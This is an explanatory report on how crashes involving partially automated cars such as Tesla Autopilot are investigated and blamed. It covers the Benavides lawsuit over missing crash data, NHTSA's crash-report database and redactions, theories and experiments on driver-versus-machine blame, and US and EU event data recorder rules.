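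The Benavides family sued in April 2021 and Angulo in August 2022. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It normally indexes snapshots under two identifiers, one for the Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla said it had searched for both without success and had concluded that the car never sent a snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no more data to produce.

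In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker the plaintiffs were consulting, known online as greentheonly, strongly opposed this, and the two sides eventually agreed on another way to get the data. That October, five and a half years after the crash, greentheonly opened a copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found key data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

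The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the computers. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to keep a wrecked car, because insurers sell wrecks for parts. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access and that the same method would fail after a crash today.

### Mistake or concealment

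Tesla admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers from the start. The company called its failure to find the snapshot a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight, and its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Washington Post that Tesla had been "clumsy". The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the server copy, and that the company had persuaded the police investigator not to request the snapshot and had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car.

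The plaintiffs asked the court to declare them the winners without a trial, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective. Federal courts usually reserve such penalties for a party that acted willfully or in bad faith, and negligence is not enough. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom granted the request in part. She did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had acted on purpose, but she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data.

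Tesla's explanation is possible, since a search by identifier finds nothing if the index entry is missing, even when the files are still there. It leaves open why the entry would be missing. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Both accounts could be true if that person removed the index entry and left the files, but this would not show who did it or why.

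The judge's ruling means the plaintiffs had not proved intent, but Tesla would also hold most of the evidence of intent. A company that only has to repay the other side's costs has little reason to search harder next time.

Another Florida judge took a harsher view of Tesla in a different case, finding in October 2025 that the company had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two 2023 orders to hand over documents (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of documents and other material four days before the hearing. The finding shows that courts can sometimes establish willfulness, but it is not evidence about the Key Largo snapshot.

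### What the recovered data showed

The plaintiffs' team used the snapshot to make its own augmented video, which the jury saw. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and later a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also said recovered logs would prove the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. The times in this table assume a steady 62 mph.

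| Detection | Distance | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe, by radar (plaintiffs' claim) | 350 ft | 3.8 s |
| Vehicle, in the video | 170 ft | 1.9 s |
| Pedestrian, in the video | 116 ft | 1.3 s |

The NTSB calculated that a car braking at 1 *g* from 62 mph needs about 146 feet to stop. If the car first detected the Tahoe at 170 feet, its software had to start braking within about a quarter of a second to stop in time. If the radar detected it at 350 feet, the software had more than two seconds. The radar claim therefore matters more to the case against the car than anything in the video. However, carmakers hesitate to act on radar echoes from stationary objects, as Ford told the NTSB.

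The two sides drew different but compatible conclusions from the same video. Smith told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" the data, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The snapshot showed that Tesla had received the data and that the car had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but not whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on that road.

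### What the jury decided

Only two claims went to trial, defective design and failure to warn, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). On August 1, 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the harm, and so was McGee's negligence. It put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* gives the damages as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed a third of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages:

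0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

The snapshot mainly supported the plaintiffs' argument that the car should have recognized the Tahoe and braked. Much of their case did not depend on it. They argued that Tesla had made drivers inattentive by exaggerating what Autopilot could do, and that it had let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for. They also presented evidence of other Autopilot crashes.

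To award punitive damages, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The verdict does not show how much the missing data influenced that finding. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Washington Post that the data dispute probably had a "significant impact", but that view suits Tesla, which argues that the jury should not have heard the evidence. Nelson and the safety researcher Philip Koopman pointed to Tesla's marketing, its weak driver monitoring and its failure to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot. They did not suggest that the data dispute had inflamed the jury. Neither had worked on the case, and Koopman called his comments a "hot take".

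### The appeal

Later that month, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It objected to the evidence about the data and other crashes, and to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. It also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages that Tesla must pay. This cap would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

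Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also supported Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation says in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

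### What the national database counts

The Standing General Order (SGO) should make regulators and the public less dependent on lawsuits. It requires a company to report a crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash had any of five consequences or features:

- a death
- someone taken to a hospital
- a deployed airbag
- a vehicle towed away
- the involvement of a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian

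The 30-second window includes crashes in which the automation switched off, or the driver turned it off, just before impact. It also includes some in which the automation played no part. At 70 mph a car covers more than 900 meters in 30 seconds, so a driver could take over, drive normally and then make a mistake within that window. A report therefore shows that the system was on shortly before the crash, but does not establish that the system caused it. The part of the order that covers partial automation excludes crashes in which only automatic emergency braking or another hidden subsystem acted.

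The NTSB counted the crash reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla had filed 2,439, about 85% of the total. The next two companies had filed 99 and 60, and the rest had filed fewer than 36 each. Other carmakers also sell many cars with partial automation. Among 2023 models from nine large manufacturers other than Tesla, 54% had lane centering.

Much of the difference comes from how companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, and 83% of its reports list telematics as the source. Across all companies the figure is about 74%. These numbers allow a rough estimate of Tesla's share without telematics:

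- all reports: 2,439 / 0.85 ≈ 2,870
- reports from other sources: 26% of 2,870 ≈ 746
- Tesla's reports from other sources: 17% of 2,439 ≈ 415
- Tesla's share of these: 415 / 746 ≈ 56%

This estimate probably favors Tesla too much, because Tesla would have heard of some of those crashes in other ways. Even so, 56% is a large share. That may be because Tesla drivers use automation more, but the database does not include the miles driven with the system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it.

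### How Ford learned of its crashes

Ford had filed 35 reports by the end of 2025. It learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators asked for details because the police could not get information about the system.

Both cars could send data to Ford, but Ford had not designed its telematics to find reportable crashes, and the data did not show whether an airbag had deployed. In Philadelphia the car automatically called 911 and sent Ford some crash data, but nothing about whether BlueCruise was on. Ford listed telematics as the source for only two of its 35 reports. One concerned a test of an experimental system. In the other, according to its description, the driver told Ford about the crash.

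The order requires companies to report crashes they know about, so a company that collects less data has fewer to report. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. It recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that the order covers. Without such a rule, comparing companies by their number of reports makes those that collect the most data look less safe.

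### Two cars that stopped in traffic

NHTSA publishes most of the information in the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold parts as confidential business information. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla blacks out three fields on nearly all of its reports: the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions.

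Lambert counted nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes by September 2026, far more than the NTSB counted through the end of 2025. New crashes could explain the gap only if Tesla's reports had risen from about 45 a month to almost 200, so Lambert and the NTSB probably used different rules for counting.

The published fields still include the city, the month, the car, its speed before the crash and the time in UTC. Lambert compares them with local news to work out which crash each report describes. Two of the matches involve 2020 Model 3s that were standing still on freeways in October 2025:

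- On October 6, a car stopped in the center eastbound lane of I-4 in Seminole County, Florida. A truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, killing the driver, as Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, recounts.
- On October 31, a pickup hit a car from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m., and the Tesla's driver died at the scene.

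In both reports, Tesla marked driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and gave the car's speed as 0 mph. No news report on the Mesa crash had mentioned driver assistance, according to *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026).

The published fields don't show why the cars stopped. The software might have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped because the driver wasn't responding to alerts. The driver might have braked, or the car might have broken down. If "engaged" means engaged at some point in the last 30 seconds, the system might have been off when the car stopped. The blacked-out description could help show which of these happened. In the Mesa report, Tesla states that it holds the car's event data recorder and telematics data, so it probably has better evidence than anyone else about what happened.

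Lambert has since matched more fatal crashes to Tesla's reports. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) covers a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covers one on the state's Route 55. On November 18, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. It is unclear from the headlines whether the drivers were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, which have quite different abilities.

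### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some crash data secret. A competitor who could match every crash description to the software version involved might learn which situations the software handles badly and how quickly updates fixed them. Companies must also report a crash within five days of learning of it, when their first account may be wrong, and lawyers or journalists could treat that account as an admission. Detailed descriptions can expose the private lives of the people involved.

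These reasons justify some redactions, but not redacting the same three fields in almost every report. Other large carmakers publish their descriptions and still compete. Drivers ought to know anyway whether a system was designed for a certain road. The redactions also don't protect privacy well, since Lambert could identify the crashes from the remaining fields. NHTSA receives the full reports, so the secrecy mainly affects families, local police and independent researchers. It can also hurt Tesla, because readers who see only "Verified Engaged" can't tell when the driver was to blame.

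According to Popa, the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at the company's request. Drivers in the Netherlands therefore can't read why the regulator considered the system safe.

### NHTSA's Full Self-Driving inquiry

Even a company with good telematics may not have a complete list of crashes involving its cars. In October 2024, prompted by four crashes reported under the SGO, NHTSA began investigating how Full Self-Driving performs in glare, dust and other conditions that reduce camera visibility. The investigation covers about 2.4 million Teslas. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage before a possible recall.

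NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which explains the upgrade, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In the material Tesla supplied, the agency found further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

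Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes that occurred with the system engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period, but gives no estimate of how many crashes might be missing. Tesla already files most of the reports in the database, but its 2,439 reports may not cover all of its reportable crashes.

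Reports can also arrive late. The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and NHTSA dates Tesla's report to June 27, 2024, seven months later. Companies then had one day to report a death after learning of it, but NHTSA does not state when Tesla learned of this one.

Tesla began work on an update to its visibility detection the day after it filed that report. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA would depend largely on Tesla for the sensor data and software needed to check that figure.

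## How people assign blame between driver and car

Police officers, jurors and newspaper readers blame someone for a crash whether or not anyone has recovered the data. Scholars have offered three main accounts of how blame goes wrong when a computer shares the driving. Helen Nissenbaum wrote about people who should answer for harm but don't, Andreas Matthias about harm for which nobody can fairly answer, and Madeleine Clare Elish about blame that falls on the wrong person. Causal models like Kacianka and Pretschner's can show whose action would have changed the outcome, but not whom people will blame, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

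### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for everyone to avoid answering for harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, restate and update the argument. It starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for harm if they caused it by acting faultily. Accountable people step forward and answer for such harm. Nissenbaum described four barriers that stop this from happening:

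- **Many hands:** so many people and companies contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose fault caused the harm.
- **Bugs:** developers treat software errors as natural hazards, so an avoidable mistake looks like bad luck.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the computer and stop looking for the humans behind it.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies own their software but disclaim responsibility for it in the terms of use.

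All four apply to cars. The work of many hands includes the interfaces between components, such as the one between Uber's software and Volvo's brakes. The Philadelphia driver who told police that her Ford was in "auto drive" was in effect blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet causes a death without intending anything.

Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has strengthened the second barrier, because even a well-trained model gets some cases wrong. Suppose a carmaker knows that its camera software recognises 98% of stopped cars. It can describe any fatal miss as one of the expected 2%. But the company decided that 98% was good enough, and it can be held accountable for that decision.

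The best reply to Nissenbaum is that these barriers are practical and people can remove them. Cooper and colleagues largely agree. They regard tracing harm through many hands as a technical problem that engineers can address, and note that better testing tools can make a once "inevitable" bug look like negligence. A carmaker could lower the first barrier considerably by storing the signal that shows whether the driver's request or the system's took priority, but it may prefer not to know.

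### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), makes a more radical claim. For some machines, he argues, nobody is to blame, however well investigators trace the fault. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the maker to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for harm if the machine works as specified, and the maker answers if it doesn't.
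3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them has enough control, so it would be unjust to blame either.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. If you use it normally and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. For the third step, he imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour.

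The third step does not describe the subsystems in the crashes investigated so far. Engineers chose Ford's 65 mph rule and Uber's one-second delay. A neural network that recognises vehicles may be hard to interpret, but if it changes only through updates, the maker can at least test each version before releasing it.

The second step is more useful for cars. Ford did not mention the 65 mph rule in its manual, so by Matthias's reasoning it never passed control over that behaviour to the driver and kept some of the responsibility. This doesn't excuse a driver who ignored the instruction to supervise, because that instruction was in the manual.

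*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap. It distinguishes cases in which nobody is responsible from cases in which it is hard to tell who is. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, one crew member had left the doors open, another person had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to say how much each was. Most disputed car crashes are more like the ferry case than Matthias's lift.

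The chapter also argues that designers who can't predict every decision a system will make have a greater duty to consider in advance what might go wrong. People who neglect a duty that comes with their role can be blamed. Matthias treats unpredictability as an excuse, though he concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) argue that a designer can be legally liable for an accident if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that type of accident and a precaution the designer did not take. They apply this to the case of Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla responded that "the fundamental premise of both moral and legal liability is a broken promise", and that it had broken none, since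 Huang knew that Autopilot was imperfect. But nearly 70 years of research had shown that people are bad at supervising automation, so Canellas and Haga consider crashes like Huang's foreseeable.

This is a convincing answer to Matthias for partial automation, but designers and companies can't always be held to account. A crash could still happen when the company was careful and the driver attentive, and then nobody would be at fault. Matthias points out that society already handles such accidents by sharing the cost, for example through insurance. Even when a company is responsible, a family may struggle to prove it if the car's module saved no data, as happened in San Antonio.

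### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes this as disproportionate blame for human operators who had limited control over an automated system.

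This could happen with partial automation. If the system fails, the driver's mistake is obvious to everyone at the scene, whereas engineers made the relevant design decisions years earlier and elsewhere.

But the nearest human may deserve the blame. The Tempe safety driver was watching a video, and the Philadelphia driver was drunk. An observer can also blame the driver and the carmaker equally heavily. To show that there is a moral crumple zone, researchers therefore need to show that people blame drivers more than their control over the car warrants, or that the driver's presence makes people excuse the machine.

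### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

After the first fatal Autopilot crash, in May 2016, an unsupported rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) mention the case in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, which reports five online studies of Americans.

Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, controlled the car, and a second was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. A machine supervised by a human resembles Autopilot, and a human backed up by a machine resembles a car with emergency intervention. In most of the studies, participants rated how much each driver deserved blame and how much each had caused the death, both on 100-point scales, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

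In one scenario, the first driver was on a safe course and the second steered into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver made the mistake, and it mattered little whether that was the human or the machine. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's blame rating by about 64 points.

In the other scenario, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing, so both were at fault. An earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the average ratings from the first study:

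| Driving | Supposed to step in | Rating of the one driving | Rating of the one supposed to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants' blame ratings for the human were almost the same whether the human's partner was a person or a machine. Their ratings for the machine were 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was a human than when it was another machine. Participants therefore seem to have excused the machine because a human was there, without blaming the human much more. This supports only half of the crumple zone idea, because the human's presence protects the machine but the human does not absorb the blame that the machine avoids.

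The second study added a car with no automation. Its driver received a rating of 76, compared with 70 for a human supervising a machine. Someone who thinks supervisors have much less control than drivers could reasonably consider 70 too high.

The extra blame for humans when both had erred varied greatly between the studies:

| Study | Participants compared | What they read | Extra points for the human |
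|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Mock news article | 2.6 |

Participants in the first four studies were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The fifth study used the same set-up as the fourth but with a nationally representative sample, so the drop in the effect from 10.7 points to 2.6 probably comes from who took part. The effect in the representative sample is small but statistically clear, with a plausible range of about 0.9 to 4.3 points. Since juries come from the general public, the result from this sample is the most relevant for predicting what they will do.

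Awad and colleagues do not know why people blame the machine less than the human. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference. People may find a human's choice a more satisfying explanation of a crash than a machine's malfunction.

### Drivers who could not react in time

In these scenarios the human could have steered away, but real drivers who have been supervising automation for an hour may be unable to respond in time. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested whether people take this into account when assigning blame.

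They recruited 250 people with driving licences through Prolific and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car had driven itself successfully for a long time when it met a situation it could not handle and requested an immediate takeover. Robyn failed to take control, and the car crashed. Before that, Robyn had been:

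- paying full attention
- looking for a podcast on the car's screen
- thinking about dinner
- reading news articles on the screen
- daydreaming about a holiday

Participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control, then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. In the statistical model, Robyn's responsibility rating was 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale.

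Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame Robyn less for it. If anything, they blamed Robyn more when distracted than when attentive. The results are consistent with a reduction of at most about 2 points of blame for every 10 points of lost ability.

Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because they think responsibility should fall as ability falls. One could reply in the participants' defense that people who give up their ability by choice have no excuse, which is why we don't forgive drunk drivers for reacting slowly. That reply is stronger for the driver who read the news than for the one whose mind wandered, since mind-wandering is hard to prevent during a dull task. Yet participants blamed both kinds of distraction about equally and gave similar reasons, so they may not have given the difference much thought.

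Many participants reasoned that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known from the manual that it needed supervision. The researchers did not tell participants how badly people supervise automation, and they leave open whether this information would have changed the ratings. Of the 250 recruits, 201 had never or rarely driven with partial automation.

The gap in blame between driver and machine is far larger here than in any of the studies by Awad and colleagues. One likely reason is that Robyn's car requested a takeover, whereas the machine in the other studies simply failed to avoid the pedestrian. A car that gives a warning seems less at fault. Neither set of scenarios describes a silent failure.

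Some participants objected in their comments that a car is only a machine and cannot be to blame. These participants generally held both the manufacturer and the driver *less* responsible. Nissenbaum's account might instead lead one to expect that people who refuse to make the computer a scapegoat will blame the company. The finding looks more like Matthias's gap, although he was writing about what is just, which a survey cannot establish.

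### What the driver could do, and what the driver knew

Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which participants shifted blame to the car or its maker when the driver could not override the automation, for instance because the car had no steering wheel or pedals. The autonomous ambulances paper describes research in which people held humans less responsible at higher levels of automation, partly because they thought the humans had less control. However, people seem not to consider whether a driver who had controls also had time to use them.

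Neither Awad and colleagues nor Beckers and colleagues varied what the driver knew about the car. Their drivers had a clearly defined job, and the only question was whether they did it. A driver who does not know that a subsystem exists, or that it stops responding above a certain speed, is in a different position.

A simple experiment based on the Mach-E could test whether an omission in the manual affects blame. All participants would read about the same crash, in which a car on adaptive cruise control hits a stopped vehicle at 70 mph. In one version, the manual would state that the system ignores stopped vehicles above 65 mph, and in another it would leave this out. The omission should shift blame to the maker if people reason as Matthias does about manuals, but it should change very little if they care only whether the driver had a steering wheel. Some shift seems likely, because people's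 judgements of blame also depend on whether someone could have foreseen the harm.

Participants in both sets of experiments also knew exactly what the driver and the car had done, which is often in dispute after a real crash. In the first study by Awad and colleagues, participants gave a machine that wrongly steered into a pedestrian a rating of 84 and the human driver 19. If lane keeping assistance did this in a real car and nothing recorded it, the driver would appear to have swerved, and those ratings might well be reversed. Knowing who made the mistake shifted ratings by about 64 points, while the bias against humans shifted them by 17 at most, so missing data can distort blame much more than this bias does.

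### From short scenarios to real decisions

Awad and colleagues predict that juries will tend to absolve carmakers when both driver and car have erred, which would put too little pressure on the companies to improve their designs. They suggest federal safety rules instead. As a precedent, they note that before the 1960s people blamed crashes on drivers, and carmakers protected occupants better only after the law required it.

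They acknowledge that their participants knew the crashes were invented, but note that invented scenarios mainly mislead researchers about how people would *act*, and may be a better guide to how people judge others.

The Benavides jury, which put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, offers a rough comparison. Participants in the experiments rated each party separately, but one can turn their ratings into shares. For a human supervising a machine, the first study gives:

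73 / (73 + 57) ≈ 56% for the human

The same calculation for the representative sample gives about 51%. The jury leaned the same way as the participants, but more strongly. But it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which hardly puts too little pressure on the company. The jurors had heard far more evidence than the participants, who judged Robyn after reading a short story. One verdict can't settle the matter, especially since the cases that reach a jury are not typical of crashes.

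Jurors also read news reports about crashes. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers reports from January 2015 to August 2025. In those reports, distracted driving made up 28.7% of the contributing factors in crashes of cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. This could be because automation makes drivers less attentive, as IIHS found with Volvo's Pilot Assist, or because reporters and police look harder for distraction when a car has automation. Research described in the autonomous ambulances paper found that social media users blamed the publicity for automated cars as well as the drivers and the systems. The scenarios did not give participants the option of blaming publicity.

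Unlike participants in an experiment, prosecutors have to decide whether they can prove that a particular person or company committed a crime, and a driver's conduct is usually easier to prove than a company's. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability and later charged the safety driver. One would expect this outcome from the moral crumple zone, but prosecutors with no bias against the driver could have reached it too.

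Insurers have less reason to ask who deserves blame, because their payments depend on policies and liability law. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer pays first when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The law does not cover partially automated cars. To recover its costs from the maker of one, an insurer needs evidence that the car was defective.

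## Laws on recording crash data and proving a defect

Two kinds of law determine whether an insurer or an injured person can get evidence of a defect. Recording rules specify what data a car must store, while liability rules specify who must hand over evidence and what a court may assume when there is none.

### What American cars must record

Part 563 of the US federal vehicle regulations sets the minimum data that an event data recorder (EDR) must record, but it does not require carmakers to fit one. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of cars from model year 2021 have an EDR, according to the NTSB. The required data include the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the driver pressed the brake. Until recently, the rule required five seconds of data from before the crash, with two readings a second.

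NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second. Research for the agency had found that five seconds of data often missed the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or when a car left the road. The faster rate should also help detect pedal errors. Readings half a second apart have a 40% chance of missing a 0.3-second press of the accelerator, but readings a tenth of a second apart would always record it. Even 20 seconds of data would have missed the start of the Gangneung incident, which lasted about 30 seconds.

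Carmakers originally had until September 2027 to meet the new standard for event data recorders (EDRs), but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) extended the deadline. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped cars must now comply from September 2028, and the share rises in steps to 100% from September 2031.

Neither version requires any data on automation. A compliant log could show that a car slowed sharply while the driver's foot was off the brake, but not whether automatic emergency braking (AEB), adaptive cruise control (ACC) or energy recovery slowed it. The NTSB has asked for such data since 2017. NHTSA planned in 2024 to seek comments on adding data about partial automation, but dropped the plan in 2025.

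After the BlueCruise crashes, for which important data were missing, the NTSB again called for better data recording. It wants every new car with partial automation to record whether its assistance systems were available, whether they engaged or failed to, what alerts they gave and what faults they had. That would be a big improvement, though the list omits which command took priority when the driver's and a subsystem's conflicted.

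A 2015 federal law makes the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others may read the data only in certain cases, such as under a court order or for safety research that does not identify the owner. The law does not give owners the same right to data in other modules or on the manufacturer's servers, which usually hold the evidence about automation.

### Europe's five seconds

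EU law adopts *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which requires cars to record data for the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second, the same as the old American rule. UNECE, a UN commission whose vehicle rules many countries share, wrote the regulation. The NTSB contrasts American inaction with the EU, but it reports that new cars there must record the state of all their safety systems for 30 seconds before a crash.

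The NTSB is right about what the EDR must record, which matters more here. It must log twice a second whether AEB was off, inactive, warning, braking or faulty. It must also log similar data for ACC and several kinds of automated steering, if the car has them. If the data show AEB "actively engaged" while the brake pedal was off, an investigator knows that AEB was braking the car, but not what its sensors had detected.

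The entries on AEB, ACC and steering are also newer than the NTSB's account suggests. According to EUDARTS's *EDR in Europe*, EDRs became compulsory for all newly registered cars in July 2024, but the entries became compulsory for those cars only in July 2026. Many older cars with EDRs may therefore lack these entries.

A larger gap concerns what starts a recording. The EDR saves an event when an airbag or similar restraint fires, when a system that protects pedestrians deploys, or when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Very hard braking, at 1 *g*, changes it by less than that:

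9.8 m/s² × 0.15 s ≈ 1.5 m/s ≈ 5.3 km/h

So if AEB brakes for no reason and nothing hits the car, the EDR need not keep any record.

A draft amendment would close this gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) summarises a version from August 2026 in which a braking demand from AEB would be enough to start a recording. The recording would also include the status of partial automation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a related draft lists the accelerator pedal and the throttle as separate entries. This would be valuable in disputes like Bookout's, because an open throttle with a released pedal would suggest that the electronics were at fault.

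Governments and carmakers still disagree about how often the recorder should take readings. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany wants the data on partial automation because these systems are already involved in real crashes, while OICA, the carmakers' international association, has raised concerns about the scope. Even if the draft passes, countries would have to keep accepting some approvals under the older versions until September 2033.

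### Who may read a European recorder

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) requires that investigators be able to read the EDR's data through the car's standard diagnostic port or, if the crash has broken the port, directly from the recorder. Carmakers must tell approval authorities how to retrieve and interpret the data. This should make European police less dependent on carmakers than the BlueCruise investigators were.

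The legal right to use the data is less clear. The EU's General Safety Regulation, which made EDRs compulsory, gives national authorities access to the data only for accident research and analysis. Ritsema van Eck and Vellinga, legal scholars at the University of Groningen, note that the data could also be useful to prosecutors and parties to civil cases, but that EDRs raise significant data protection concerns.

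To protect privacy, the rules do not require the EDR to store the date, time, location or vehicle identification number, and an EDR report must not contain anything that links it to a person. These limits make it harder to prove that a log belongs to a particular crash, since the EDR holds at least three events and one might be an old bump in a car park. The EDR does count how many times someone has started the car, so an investigator can work out how many starts ago each event happened.

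The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, considers the Commission's reading of the privacy rules too strict. Global Highways' *Road safety concern Europe highlighted* reports that the council wants authorised investigators to have the time and location of a crash. The council seems right, because an EDR saves data only around a crash and so cannot track a driver's movements, and investigators usually already know where and when the crash happened.

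### Recorders for automated driving

The 30-second figure may come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that drives the car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. A car with such a system needs a second recorder, the *data storage system for automated driving*. Anyone who reads the car's EDR must also be able to retrieve the second recorder's entries from at least the last 30 seconds before the EDR was triggered.

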